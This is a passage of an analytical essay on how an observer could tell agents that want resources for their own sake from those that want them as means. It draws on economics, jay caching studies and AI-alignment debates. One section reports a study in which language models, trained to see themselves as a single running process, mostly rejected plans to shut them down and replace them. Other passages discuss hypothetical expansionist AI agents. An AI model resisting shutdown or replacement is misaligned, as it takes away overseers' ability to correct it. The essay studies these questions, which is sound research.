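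Heath and colleagues mainly used the idea to explain how goals affect people's feelings, effort, persistence and performance. Jarecki and Rieskamp, in *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, studied risk directly by giving people goals such as earning at least $100 in five choices. People's choices came close to the best possible strategy, but a version of prospect theory with a reference point that depended on the distance to the goal was the best-fitting model for 63% of participants. So someone who takes almost exactly the risks that a real need would justify may still be reacting to the target number itself.

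### Moving the target

A terminal accumulator could have a threshold too. Someone might want to be a millionaire without having plans for the money, and care much less about the second million. Consider an agent whose utility is 1 if it holds at least 100 units on the final date and 0 if it holds less. Its expected utility is its probability of reaching 100, which is also what the builder that needs 100 units tries to maximise. Given the same options, the two agents take the same risks all the way to the deadline. A builder that wants as many monuments as possible, and can make √w of them from w units, never shows this change in risk-taking. Gambling to reach a certain amount is therefore good evidence that an agent has a threshold, but it doesn't show whether the agent wants resources as an end or as a means.

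The observer can learn more by changing how much energy the monument needs. Suppose each agent holds 120 units just before the deadline and can either keep them or take a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with 80 or 160.

| Agent | Monument needs 100 | Monument needs 150 | Monument needs 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder that wants one monument | keeps 120 | gambles | is indifferent |
| Terminal accumulator with a threshold at 100 | keeps 120 | keeps 120 | keeps 120 |
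| Terminal accumulator with utility √w | keeps 120 | keeps 120 | keeps 120 |
| Builder that wants as many monuments as possible | keeps 120 | keeps 120 | keeps 120 |

Only the builder that wants one monument changes its choice. If an agent starts gambling when the monument requires more energy, it probably wants energy for the monument. An agent that doesn't start gambling may still be a builder with an open-ended goal, because raising the energy required for every monument in proportion doesn't affect that builder's gambles.

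Hunger made the juncos expect less food, but it didn't change how much they needed. Cold increases how much they need, since a bird uses more energy to keep warm. In 1990 Caraco and colleagues found that yellow-eyed juncos preferred a constant amount of food at 19 °C and a variable amount at 1 °C. Lowering the temperature is close to moving the target, but it may also have made the birds hungrier. A bird that wanted food only as an end could then have changed its choices in the same way. The observer should try to change what energy is needed for without changing anything else about the agent.

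People have also responded to a requirement that experimenters invented. In an experiment that Behaviorist Book Club summarises, four adults chose between trials of fixed length and trials of variable length with the same average. They had to finish five trials within a time limit to earn points they could exchange for money. The experimenters changed the time limit to make this easier or harder, and the summary lists a large effect on their choices.

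Such experiments are less informative if the agent treats any announced number as a goal. If the observer tells a terminal accumulator that the new target is 150, it might adopt 150 as a reference point and gamble to reach it, even though it doesn't care about monuments. It would be better to make stone harder to cut and let the agent work out how much energy the monument now needs. The observer should also check whether the agent compares itself with others. An agent whose end is to have more energy than its neighbour has a threshold that moves whenever the neighbour's stock does. If harder stone makes the neighbour gather more, this agent may start taking risks too.

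Timing is also a problem in year 500, because a builder with centuries left can usually make up a shortfall by ordinary gathering. The observer could raise the monument's needs above what the builder could gather by year 1000. The builder should then be willing to take a rare chance of a very large gain, even at poor odds, unless it expects a better chance later.

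## What the agent will give up resources for

An observer can also offer the agent something in exchange for its energy. Suppose a mason comes to the monument-builder in year 500 and offers to build part of the monument at once for one unit of energy. The builder's reservation price is the least progress toward its goal, measured here in metres of monument, for which it will give up that unit. The builder should sell whenever the mason offers more metres than the unit would build later. A pure terminal accumulator should refuse however many metres the mason offers, unless it can sell the monument for energy.

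An agent that wants energy both for its own sake and for building will trade it away, but only for more than a pure builder would accept. Suppose the agent will later use a unit of energy to build one metre, and it values the metre at 8 and having the unit in the meantime at 2. Giving up the unit loses the agent 10, so it needs at least 1.25 metres in return, while a pure builder would accept anything over 1. The extra quarter of a metre measures how much the agent wants energy for its own sake.

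### Why refusal proves little

A builder that can invest its energy should turn down many offers that look generous. At 10% growth a year, one unit of energy becomes 6.7 units in 20 years. If a unit still builds one metre then, as it does today, a builder that plans to start in 20 years should reject any offer of less than 6.7 metres for a unit now. The table shows the least it should accept for one unit.

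| Growth per year | Starts in 20 years | Starts in 100 years | Starts in 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 metres | 2.7 metres | 145 metres |
| 5% | 2.7 metres | 132 metres | 39 billion metres |
| 10% | 6.7 metres | 13,800 metres | 5 × 10²⁰ metres |

Nobody could keep up 10% growth for 500 years, but even at 1%, a builder in year 500 that plans to start in year 1000 should refuse 100 metres for a unit that would build only one metre today, because the unit would build more than 100 metres by then. A single refusal therefore fits both wanting resources as an end and wanting them as a means, like Alice's choice of vegetables in the example from Marklund and colleagues.

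The observer therefore has to raise the offer until patience no longer explains a refusal, and how high that is depends on what the builder expects. If it expects stone to become 3% more expensive each year, it will expect its unit to build only 3.7 metres in 20 years, so it should accept an offer of 4 metres. Diminishing returns also lower the offer a builder should accept. The builder that can make √w monuments from w units will have 6.7 times as much energy in 20 years, but each unit will then add less than a unit adds today. This builder should give up a unit for 2.6 times what it would add today.

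Warren Buffett, the American investor, kept most of his wealth for decades while saying that it would go to charity. He explained why to Loomis (2006), in *Warren Buffett gives it away*. He thought philanthropy would be just as important in 20 years, so people whose money was growing quickly should fund it then and leave today's giving to people whose money was growing more slowly. When Loomis suggested that this theory fit what he wanted to do, Buffett laughed and agreed, because he was having fun investing. For a while he had also thought about keeping control of his company, Berkshire Hathaway. Both the theory and the fun gave him a reason not to give the money away sooner, so we can't tell from his waiting how much each one mattered.

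People may also ask a high price for something just because they own it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to a random half of their participants and let everyone trade. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about half should have gone to new owners who valued them more. Significantly fewer changed hands, because people wanted much more money to give up a mug than others would pay for one. When participants traded tokens that could only be exchanged for money, they traded as many as predicted.

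This is encouraging for the observer, because people were reluctant to sell things they might use but not things they wanted only as a means. However, each participant knew exactly what a token was worth, while the builder can only estimate what its energy will build. Owners still sold some mugs, so asking a high price is much weaker evidence of a terminal motive than refusing every price.

### Giving energy to an ally

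The observer can avoid the problem of growth by offering to move the energy to another agent that will keep investing it. Suppose this agent shares the builder's final goal and will use the energy as well as the builder would. A builder that trusts it will not care which of them has the energy, while an agent that values its own holdings will refuse to give any away.

A builder that is indifferent between keeping its energy and giving it away might still refuse, so it is better to choose a slightly more capable recipient. If the builder's energy grows by 10% a year and the recipient's by 11%, a unit becomes 8.1 units in 20 years with the recipient, compared with 6.7 with the builder. The builder should then hand over its energy, because the monument will be about 20% larger.

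A terminal accumulator that values energy no matter who holds it would also accept this offer. To tell it apart from the builder, the observer could choose a recipient that will build an equally large monument but finish it before year 1000. The builder loses nothing by agreeing, but an agent that wants as much energy as possible to exist in year 1000 should refuse, because the recipient will have used up the energy by then.

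Buffett eventually made a transfer of this kind in 2006, when he pledged 85% of his Berkshire stock to five foundations, with five-sixths of the shares going to the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. He told Loomis that it made sense to find someone better equipped than himself, and that he had no reason to wait once he had found the right vehicle for his goal. The foundation would have two years to prepare, and would then have to spend the value of his gift every year. The gifts would continue only while Bill or Melinda Gates was active there.

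An agent that is willing to give may still pass over a particular recipient. *Even before he was wealthy, Warren Buffett planned to give away all his money* (Pringle, 2026) reports that about $48 billion went through the Gates Foundation over 19 years. In July 2026 Buffett gave just under $6 billion more to foundations run by or associated with his family, and none to the Gates Foundation. Organisations run by his family will receive the rest of his shares by 2034. Buffett said this change was perhaps inevitable as his children grew older, and that they were capable of achieving their parents' aims. Someone who had suggested only the Gates Foundation that year might have thought he wanted to keep his money, so an observer should offer the agent several possible recipients.

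An agent's willingness to give up resources can also depend on whether it regards the recipient as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained copies of five language models to give different answers about what "I" refers to. Some copies learned that they were their objective, and that any system pursuing the same objective was also them. Others learned that they were one running process and would end when it stopped. The training dialogues did not cover what the models wanted.

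The researchers then asked each model to approve or reject a plan to shut it down and give its work to another running model. The replacement was an identical copy in one version of the plan and an unrelated model in the other.

| What the model had learned that it was | Approved an identical replacement | Approved an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Its objective | 95% | 52% |
| One running process | 11% | 5% |
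| Nothing in particular (no extra training) | 47% | 58% |

These choices were hypothetical, but the experiment suggests a way the transfer offer could mislead. A terminal accumulator that regards its copies as itself could give them all its energy and still count that energy as its own. It would look like the builder, so the observer should not use a copy of the agent as the recipient.

### Paying now for progress later

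In a forward contract, the agent gives up resources today for progress on a later date. Suppose the builder plans to start in 20 years, and a contractor offers to add 7 metres to the monument then in exchange for one unit of resources now. The builder should sign, because the unit would build only 6.7 metres if the builder kept it until then. Patience can't explain a refusal, because the contract adds more to the monument on the date the builder is waiting for.

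The contract also needs less energy up front than an immediate offer. A mason who builds 7 metres today needs 7 units of energy today. A contractor can invest the builder's one unit, which at 10.5% growth a year will become 7.4 units by the time the work is due. The same approach works for much longer waits, where no observer could provide an immediate offer high enough to rule out patience.

The observer can learn more by offering a second contract that pays in energy instead of metres.

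| Agent | 7 metres in 20 years | 7 units of energy in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Builder that starts in 20 years | signs | signs |
| Terminal accumulator that values its stock in 20 years | refuses | signs |
| Terminal accumulator that values its stock only until then | refuses | refuses |
| Builder that is sure the contractor will cheat | refuses | refuses |

An agent that signs only the energy contract trusts the contractor and is willing to wait, but doesn't want the monument enough to give up energy for it. If an agent refuses both contracts, the observer can't tell whether it distrusts the contractor or wants to keep its energy in the meantime.

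A builder that partly distrusts the contractor will ask for more metres of monument in exchange for its energy, but not an infinite number. If it thinks the contractor is only 50% likely to do the work, it should ask for at least 13.5 metres. The builder might also want energy for emergencies, when metres of monument would be useless. The observer should therefore ask for one unit from a large stock, because a builder with thousands of units is unlikely to need that one.

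### Agreeing to avoid waste

Competing agents often waste resources trying to get ahead of each other, and an observer could offer to help them stop. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasted how two kinds of agent would respond. A paperclip maximiser wants resources so that it can make as many paperclips as possible. What Carlsmith called a "locust" just wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

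Suppose an agent can travel 1% faster by burning the galaxies it reaches, but this leaves only a tenth of their matter. The extra speed lets it reach about 3% more galaxies in the same time, since the volume it covers grows with the cube of its speed. A paperclip maximiser with no rivals would therefore end up with about a tenth as much matter if it burned the galaxies as it would if it didn't, and so about a tenth as many paperclips.

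A rival could make the burning worthwhile. If the faster agent gets every galaxy that both are trying to reach, a maximiser that doesn't burn loses them all to a rival that does. But if two maximisers both burn, they arrive together and share the tenth that remains. They would still arrive together if neither burned, and each would have about ten times as much matter. They should therefore agree to stop if they can trust each other to keep the agreement.

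The locust would refuse to stop burning matter because it doesn't regard the burning as waste. Stopping would slow it down, and the saved matter would be useful only if the locust could later turn it into speed. If saving the matter would bring more speed over the whole journey than burning it now, a patient locust should agree to stop.

Carlsmith conceded that the example is slightly unfair, because it makes the locust want the very thing others hope to negotiate away. Whether such agents would win a competition is a separate question.

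A terminal accumulator that values its stock of energy would also agree to stop, because burning galaxies depletes that stock. So would an agent that values its yearly gains and counts burned matter as a loss. The offer can therefore expose an agent that values how fast it gains or consumes resources and ignores its losses, but it can't distinguish the monument-builder from an agent that wants a large store of energy for its own sake.

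Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes a similar argument about states. Fighting uses up resources, so both sides would be better off reaching the same outcome without it. Fearon makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting "for its own sake, as a consumption good".

But a slight enjoyment of fighting wouldn't rule out a deal. Suppose two agents both want the same 100 units and are equally likely to win a fight, which would use up 20 units from each side. Each expects a net gain of 30 units from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives them more than 30. If one of them enjoys fighting as much as having 25 extra units, the fight is worth 55 to it, and it should still accept 60 units and leave the other agent 40. No division satisfies both once the enjoyment is worth more than the 40 units the fight would use up in total.

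Agents that dislike waste can also fail to reach an agreement. Fearon identifies two main reasons why states do. States know more than their rivals about their own strength and determination, and can get a better deal by exaggerating both. They may also be unable to commit to a deal that one of them would later want to break. Before concluding that an agent likes waste, the observer should let each side inspect the other's forces and should find a way to enforce an agreement.

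### Care for other means

How an agent treats things it isn't gathering may show what it wants its resources for. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a person whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake, but who has no cocoa powder. The person has to get some without breaking the eggs or melting the oven, because the cake needs those too. Once the cake is done, the person doesn't care what happens to the oven. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent pursuing something as a means has a reason not to spoil other means to the same end.

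In a second example, a chef wants a restaurant to succeed for a long time. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so has reason to look after tools and ingredients that any dish might need. Other chefs work there too, so this one should put the eggs back where the others can find them and leave the counters clear. A chef whose only goal was to bake one cake might take all the counter space and ignore everyone else.

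If this argument is right, instrumental accumulators will do less collateral damage than terminal ones. Suppose the monument-builder could dam a river and gain enough energy for 50 metres of monument, but the water would flood its quarry and deprive it of enough stone for 80 metres. The builder should leave the river alone, while a terminal accumulator that had no use for stone would build the dam. If the flood would take only 30 metres' worth of stone, both would build it.

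Even an agent that wants energy for its own sake has a reason to look after its collectors, its tools and the roads it uses to reach them. The observer therefore has to watch how the agent treats things that are useful for building monuments but not for gathering energy.

In a reply to the post, Max Harms, who writes as Raelifin, pointed out that the chefs are all working toward the same end. That alone would make them want to coordinate, so the example doesn't need the idea of an instrumental goal. On this view, the builder will be considerate to agents that help with its monument, but not necessarily to anyone else. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this limit, saying that the chef might be perfectly willing to harm a taxi driver in another city.

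Some researchers hope to extend the argument to agents with very different goals, since these often need the same things, such as clean plates, counter space and money. An agent that avoided interfering with anyone's access to those things would rarely get in others' way. The researchers also suggest building an AI system that has only instrumental goals, with no final goal above them. Harms predicted that such a system would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. In reply, a defender of the proposal said the system would do so only if this didn't interfere with what other agents needed.

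That defence assumes that the agent already cares about leaving those things for others. The monument-builder and its neighbour both need energy, but this gives the builder no reason to leave the neighbour any. If anything, the shared need makes them competitors. The builder has reason to spare the neighbour's collectors if the neighbour will help with the monument or could retaliate, but not if the builder is strong enough to do without help and ignore threats.

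Other replies described cases where pursuing a means carefully would still cause damage. In a war, one side bombs what the other needs and destroys much else too. Even agents with the same end may have to obstruct each other for a while, as when a head chef closes the restaurant for renovation and the other chefs can't cook. The builder might flood a good quarry to reach a better one, and an observer who didn't know about the second quarry could mistake the builder for an agent that wants resources as an end.

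The prediction works best for an agent that, like the builder in year 500, still has a long time to wait and doesn't know exactly what it will need. At that stage the builder should protect stone, tools and building sites that it might never use. As its plans become definite, it can stop protecting what they don't require. Once it has cut its last stone, it has no more reason to keep the quarry dry than a terminal accumulator does.

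## How the agent responds to a threat of seizure

An agent can't turn down a threat to take its energy and carry on as before, as it could with a trade. The monument-builder can respond by building early, because nobody can take energy it has already spent on the monument. This doesn't help a pure terminal accumulator, which loses its energy whether it spends it or someone seizes it. It can only defend the energy, hide it, flee with it or bargain.

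### When to build early

The expropriation hazard is the yearly chance that someone takes an agent's resources. Suppose a seizure takes everything, each unit of energy builds one metre of monument, and the builder can start now or in 20 years. If its stock grows at a continuous rate g and the hazard is a continuous rate h, then waiting t years multiplies its expected progress by exp((g − h)t).

With growth of 5% a year and a seizure hazard of 2% a year, waiting 20 years multiplies expected progress by 1.8, so the builder should wait. With a hazard of 8%, waiting multiplies it by 0.55, so the builder should spend everything immediately. It would have 2.7 times as much energy if it avoided seizure for 20 years, but the chance of that is only 20%. A terminal accumulator that cares about its stock in year 20 keeps its energy in both cases, since spending it would leave nothing on that date.

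The builder switches to building when the hazard passes its growth rate, here 5%. An agent that also wants energy for its own sake switches at a higher hazard. Suppose it values building a metre at 8 and having a unit of energy in year 20 at 2, and can still build with the energy afterwards. It should wait until the hazard passes 6.1%, or 13% if the two values are swapped. Any agent that cares about monuments at all will build if the risk of losing its energy is high enough. A sudden rush to build therefore shows only that the agent wants something besides energy, and the hazard at which the rush starts indicates roughly how much it wants that relative to energy.

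When a builder has centuries of growth ahead, an observer would learn more from a small, lasting danger of seizure than from one alarming threat. Suppose the builder faces a single raid and will be safe afterwards. With 20 years of growth at 5% ahead, it should hold on to its stock unless the raid is more than 63% likely to succeed. With 500 years of growth at 1% ahead, its stock would grow 148-fold, so it should hold on even if the raid has a 99% chance of success. But a lasting hazard of only 2% a year would be enough to make this second builder spend at once.

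If each monument takes more energy than the last, a builder has a reason to spend a little energy now even when the threat of seizure is slight. Suppose it can make √w monuments from a total of w units of energy, and it divides its spending between now and year 20. With 5% annual growth and no risk of seizure, it should save everything until year 20. With a 2% annual risk, it should spend about a fifth of its stock now, because the first few monuments take little energy and finishing them insures it against losing everything. With an 8% annual risk, it should spend its whole stock now.

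The clearest sign of an instrumental motive therefore comes when the agent stops accumulating resources. Once the builder has turned its whole store into stone, the observer has little left to predict, and the threat has made the monument smaller than it could have been. The observer could reduce the damage by threatening only a small store that the agent can't move. A builder with a hundred separate stores should spend the threatened one and keep gathering with the other ninety-nine.

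### Signs before any spending

A builder that expects its resources to be seized has a reason to prepare to build quickly. It might train masons, finish its plans and clear a road to the quarry. It would probably do some of this anyway, so the observer should check whether the preparations speed up when the threat grows. A terminal accumulator under the same threat would put that effort into walls and hiding places.

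The two agents should also choose different kinds of store. Suppose a slow store grows by 5% a year but takes a year to turn into masonry, while a fast store grows by 4% a year but the builder can spend it within a week. Raiders always give a month's notice, and neither agent can move or hide its energy in that time. The table shows the expected result per unit after 20 years, in metres for the builder and in units of energy for the terminal accumulator.

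| Hazard | Builder, slow store | Builder, fast store | Terminal accumulator, slow store | Terminal accumulator, fast store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 2% a year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 8% a year | 1.0 (spends at once) | 1.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Without a threat, both agents prefer the slow store, which takes longer to withdraw from but grows faster. Under either threat, the builder switches to the fast store so that it can keep gathering until the notice arrives and then build with everything it has. The terminal accumulator stays with the slow store because it has no use for a month to spend its resources. The observer can see this difference while both agents are still accumulating.

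The test can fail if energy that is quick to spend is also easy to carry away. People who fear confiscation may want gold because they can flee with it, whatever they want wealth for. A better test would offer energy that is convenient only for building, such as a heavy store beside the quarry.

### Owners who fear losing a resource

Economists have studied a similar choice by owners of mines, wells and forests. *Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* traces the conventional view to Long (1975), whose theory implies that a firm will overuse a resource it might lose. Oil left in the ground is a kind of saving, so a firm that fears nationalisation has a reason to pump it sooner.

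Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, treat the risk of seizure as a heavier discount on the future. If an owner can earn interest at a rate r elsewhere and has a chance π of losing the resource each period, the owner multiplies next period's expected value by (1 − π)/(1 + r). With 5% interest and an 8% chance of loss, the owner discounts the future as if the interest rate were about 14%.

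An oil company that pumps faster under threat of seizure may be storing its wealth in another form rather than spending it. If it sells the oil early and banks the money abroad, it has moved its wealth out of reach, which someone who wanted money for its own sake would also do. The observer has to follow the proceeds to see whether the company spends them on its final goal or keeps them in another store.

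The theory also leaves out the equipment an owner may need before it can use a resource. People can clear a forest with ordinary labour, but oil requires wells, pumps and pipelines. An owner who might lose this equipment has less reason to buy it. Bohn and Deacon therefore expected insecure ownership to speed up deforestation, but could not predict its overall effect on oil extraction.

The study had no direct measure of insecurity, so it used an index of political conditions, such as the type of government and how often revolutions occurred. It weighted each condition by how well that condition predicted economy-wide investment, using 3,225 observations. A difference of one standard deviation in the index, a typical gap between countries, was associated with a difference in investment of 4.3% of national output, compared with average investment of 16.3%. The study then compared the index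 with forest and oil use.

| Activity | Observations | Where ownership was one standard deviation less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Change in forest area, 1980 to 1985 | 71 countries | 2.32% worse over five years |
| Oil production as a share of known reserves | 687 | about 25% slower |
| Wells drilled per year | 643 | about 46% fewer |

The forest figure is about half the average change in the sample. The result for oil was the opposite of the conventional view, apparently because fear of seizure discouraged investment in equipment more than it sped up extraction by owners who already had equipment.

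The oil data show signs of both effects. Bohn and Deacon studied 25 countries individually and found a clear relationship between the security of ownership and the rate of production in only seven. Iran, Iraq and Oman pumped faster when ownership became less secure, while the other four pumped more slowly. Across countries, production was also faster where revolutions, assassinations and guerrilla warfare were common, controlling for the type of government. They suggest that such events signal a danger to the oil itself, while the type of government affects the safety of the equipment, but they acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

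These are correlations, and the forest result is less certain than the oil results. With a method that gives less weight to unusual countries, the estimated effect on forests fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. The oil results changed less under that method, but they come mostly from comparing countries that may differ in other relevant ways.

An agent that wants energy to build something won't always hurry when threatened with seizure. If it has no crane, and raiders would take a crane along with its energy, it may decide not to buy one and keep carving slowly by hand. The observer should check that the agent already has what it needs to build before treating the lack of a rush as a sign that it wants energy for its own sake.

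### Jays that move their food

Defending a store is also poor evidence that an agent wants it as an end. Western scrub jays hide food to eat later, and they steal from one another's stores. In 2001 Emery and Clayton tested whether the birds protect food that a possible thief has seen them hide.

Each jay had 15 minutes to hide wax worms in a tray of sand. In some trials another jay watched from the next cage, and in others a towel blocked its view. Three hours later the first jay had ten minutes alone with its tray and a new tray. It could eat the worms it found or hide them again. The jays were in three groups of seven with different histories of watching and stealing, and one group went through the experiment twice. The table gives the average share of recovered worms that the birds hid again.

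| Earlier experience | After being watched | After hiding food in private |
|---|---|---|
| Watched others hide food and stole it, first run | 44% | 6% |
| Watched others hide food and stole it, second run | 28% | 8% |
| Stole food without seeing where others hid it | 44% | 9% |
| Watched others hide food but never stole it | 10% | 6% |

The birds with experience of stealing mostly chose new hiding places for food that another jay had watched them hide. They also kept track of which food was at risk. Birds from the first group filled one tray in front of another jay and another in private, one straight after the other. They later re-hid 45% of the worms they recovered from the watched tray, but only 4% of those from the private one.

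A jay could keep some worms from a thief by eating them immediately, but it can eat only so many, and it will be hungry again later. So an agent that wants a resource only for later use can still put effort into guarding it.

Researchers disagree about why the birds move their food. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, reproduced the pattern with simulated birds that had no aim of protecting anything. Being watched stressed a simulated bird, which made it move food around while hiding it. It later remembered using more places than held food. Finding some of them empty caused more stress, which made it hide food again.

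Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this explanation on eight real jays. The birds hid peanut halves in a single tray, some while another jay watched and some in private, and later moved more of those hidden while watched. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly removed everything the birds had stored, about 14 peanuts on average. After finding their stores gone, the birds did not hide more new peanuts than they did after searching a tray that had never held any. This result counts against the idea that stress from missing food makes jays hide more, although the experiment tested only one of the model's four main predictions.

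Studies of this kind may also not be reliable. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) reported five experiments on a different species, including repeats of earlier work. They found little evidence that the birds changed where or what they hid based on what a watching jay could see or wanted to eat. But even if the scrub jays moved their food because of stress, they were protecting food they would later use, so the observer can't infer from an agent's defences that it wants energy as an end.

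### Reputation, slow building and friendly thieves

An agent may defend a store to deter later demands. Suppose a raider demands one unit of energy from the builder, and fighting would use up three. If giving in would bring five more such demands, the builder should fight. It will seem unwilling to part with any energy, when it is only protecting its reputation. The observer should therefore make a threat that nobody else will hear about and that the agent doesn't expect anyone to repeat.

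The ability to spend quickly can deter raiders. If they know that the builder will spend its whole store on construction as soon as they set out, they have nothing to gain by coming. The builder may then keep its energy for centuries without having to carry out the threat. A terminal accumulator could threaten to destroy its store, but raiders have less reason to believe it, because the accumulator would be no better off destroying the store than losing it.

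Bargaining can separate the agents more clearly. Suppose a raider is certain to take all 100 units of energy unless the agent hands over some of them for 20 years of safety, during which the rest will grow by 5% a year. The builder can build 100 metres now by spending all its energy, so it should give up at most about 63 units, because the other 37 will grow back to about 100 by year 20. The terminal accumulator gains nothing by spending its energy on building, so it should give up 80 units, or even 99. The observer can again try this with one small store to avoid ending the accumulation phase. An agent that refuses to give up 80 units may still be a terminal accumulator guarding its reputation, so the observer also has to see whether it builds.

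A builder may be unable to spend its energy before a seizure. Suppose it has 100 units, which grow by 5% a year, and can turn only 5 units a year into masonry. Growth replaces what it uses, so its stock stays at 100. With a hazard of 8% a year, it can expect 12.5 years before a seizure, long enough to build 62.5 metres, and it will still have 100 units to lose. It therefore needs guards for most of its energy, much as a terminal accumulator does. Unlike the accumulator, it starts building straight away, so an observer should look for any building at all rather than a falling stock.

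As with gifts to an ally, the builder may not resist a thief that will build the same monument just as well. A terminal accumulator that values energy no matter who holds it may not resist a thief that will keep the energy. Sohn reports in *Jay Watch* that scrub jays let their mates raid their stores, while high-ranking birds often steal from lower-ranking ones. In a later experiment, jays moved more food after a higher-ranking bird had watched them than after a mate or a lower-ranking bird had. Someone who tested a jay only with its mate might conclude that it doesn't mind losing food. The observer should choose a thief that will use up the energy on something neither agent wants, because this gives the builder a reason to build and both kinds of terminal accumulator a reason to resist.

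## How far ahead the agent plans and when it would start to spend

When nobody threatens its energy supply, the monument-builder has no reason to build before its planned date. If that date is far off, its goal has little effect on what it does today. A builder that wants a stone tower in year 1000 and one that wants a glass dome both need energy collectors in year 500. Economists have studied how long agents with different ends behave alike, first for whole economies and then for investors.

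### One road to many goals

In growth economics, turnpike theorems show that the best paths toward different distant ends run close together for most of the way. They are named after toll roads because drivers heading for different towns take the same fast road, even if it isn't the most direct, and leave it only near their destinations. Similarly, a country that wants as much steel as possible in a hundred years and one that wants as much grain should both spend most of the century producing whatever mix of goods makes the economy grow fastest. *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* (Yamamichi, 2025) traces these theorems to John von Neumann's work on economic growth.

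The monument-builder also has to stop building collectors at some point. If it needs the energy in year 1000 and a collector takes 30 years to return the energy that went into it, the builder should build its last one around year 970. But an agent that wants energy as an end and values its stock in year 1000 should also stop around year 970, since a later collector would leave it with less. Stopping therefore shows that an agent cares about a particular date, and the observer has to see what it does next to learn why.

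*Portfolio Turnpikes* (Dybvig, Rogers and Back, 1999) proves a version for investors. It concerns power utility, where utility depends on a fixed power of wealth, as √w does. If an investor values large amounts of wealth in roughly this way, its best investments approach those of an investor with exactly that utility as the final date gets further away. The result also requires payments in the distant future to be cheap to buy today. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011) states this as the condition that safe investments keep growing without limit.

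A long wait before spending can make an agent that wants resources as a means choose like one that wants them as an end. In the earlier gamble, a builder who needs n² units of energy for n monuments, plus a one-time 36 units, preferred an even chance of 0 or 225 units to a sure 64, while a terminal accumulator with utility √w took the sure 64. Suppose that whatever they receive now grows by a factor G before the final date. The builder then compares √(64G − 36) monuments with half of √(225G − 36), and the sure amount is better once G passes about 3.5. At 5% growth a year, a builder with 26 years or more to wait therefore takes the sure 64, just as the accumulator does, because the fixed 36 units matter less as the store grows.

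Some differences still show when the agent waits a long time to spend. A builder whose monuments take 1 unit each gambles no matter how far off the date is, because 112.5G is always more than 64G. This builder values large stocks differently from the accumulator, while the builder with the fee differs from the accumulator mainly in how it values small stocks.

### An investor that needs 50 units

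Suppose an investor must have at least 50 units on the final date, and its utility U is a power of whatever it has above 50. How much it should put into risky assets depends on its risk tolerance, −U′(x)/U″(x), where x is final wealth, U′ is the extra utility per unit of extra wealth, and U″ is the rate at which U′ changes with wealth. Its risk tolerance is proportional to x − 50, whereas without the 50-unit minimum it would be proportional to x.

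In Yamamichi's formula, if the prospects of the available investments stay constant, the amount in risky assets is proportional to the present value of this final risk tolerance. The present value of the investor's final wealth is the wealth W it has now. A sure 50 units in T years has a present value of 50 exp(−rT), where r is the safe interest rate. The investor should therefore put into risky assets

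1 − 50 exp(−rT)/W

times what an investor with no such need would. In effect, it sets aside just enough in the safe asset to become 50 units by the final date, then invests the rest as if it had no minimum.

The table uses a safe rate of 3%. The third column assumes the investor has 100 units at each point. The last column follows one investor that has 100 units when 100 years remain and whose wealth then grows by 5% a year.

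| Years left | Units set aside | Risky share, compared with no need, if W = 100 | The same, if wealth grows from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 11.2 | 89% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 37.0 | 63% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 48.5 | 51% | 99.7% |

An investor with 100 units and one year left is plainly more cautious than one with no minimum, but with a century left the two look almost the same. In the last column, where the investor's wealth grows faster than the safe rate, the need becomes harder to see as the date approaches, because the 50 units it needs become a tiny part of the total. The investor would reveal its need only after heavy losses. For example, with 60 units and one year left, it would hold only 19% as much in risky assets as an investor with no minimum.

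*Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model* (2014) quotes Cox and Huang, who proved an early version of the theorem, on the intuition behind it. When interest is positive, any payment with an upper limit costs almost nothing today if it is far enough in the future. At 3% interest, the cost halves with every 23 years of delay. If the investor has 100 units and needs 50 in 500 years, that need changes its risky investments by about one part in 6.5 million. Without interest, it would have to set aside the full 50 units however far away the payment was, so an observer could see its caution from the start.

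#### Where the theorem stops

Dybvig and colleagues criticised their own result on two grounds, the first being that convergence often takes too long to matter. Someone with 100 units and 30 years until retirement should still hold about 20% less in risky assets than someone with no minimum. The delay is less of a problem for the monument-builder, which has centuries to wait.

Their second criticism is that strategies don't converge when investors withdraw money to consume along the way. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) shows that the investments still converge if the investor is not too cautious about at least one of two things, its consumption along the way or its final wealth. Such withdrawals also help the observer, since a builder that puts up a small monument every century has already shown something about its goal.

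The way an agent values resources may also keep changing however large its stock grows. Huberman and Ross proved in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions* that investment strategies converge only if relative risk aversion, an investor's caution about gambling a given share of its wealth, also converges. An agent that can start new projects at 100 units, 1,000 units, 10,000 units and so on might keep alternating between bolder and more cautious behavior however rich it gets. A distant spending date would hide this kind of goal less well.

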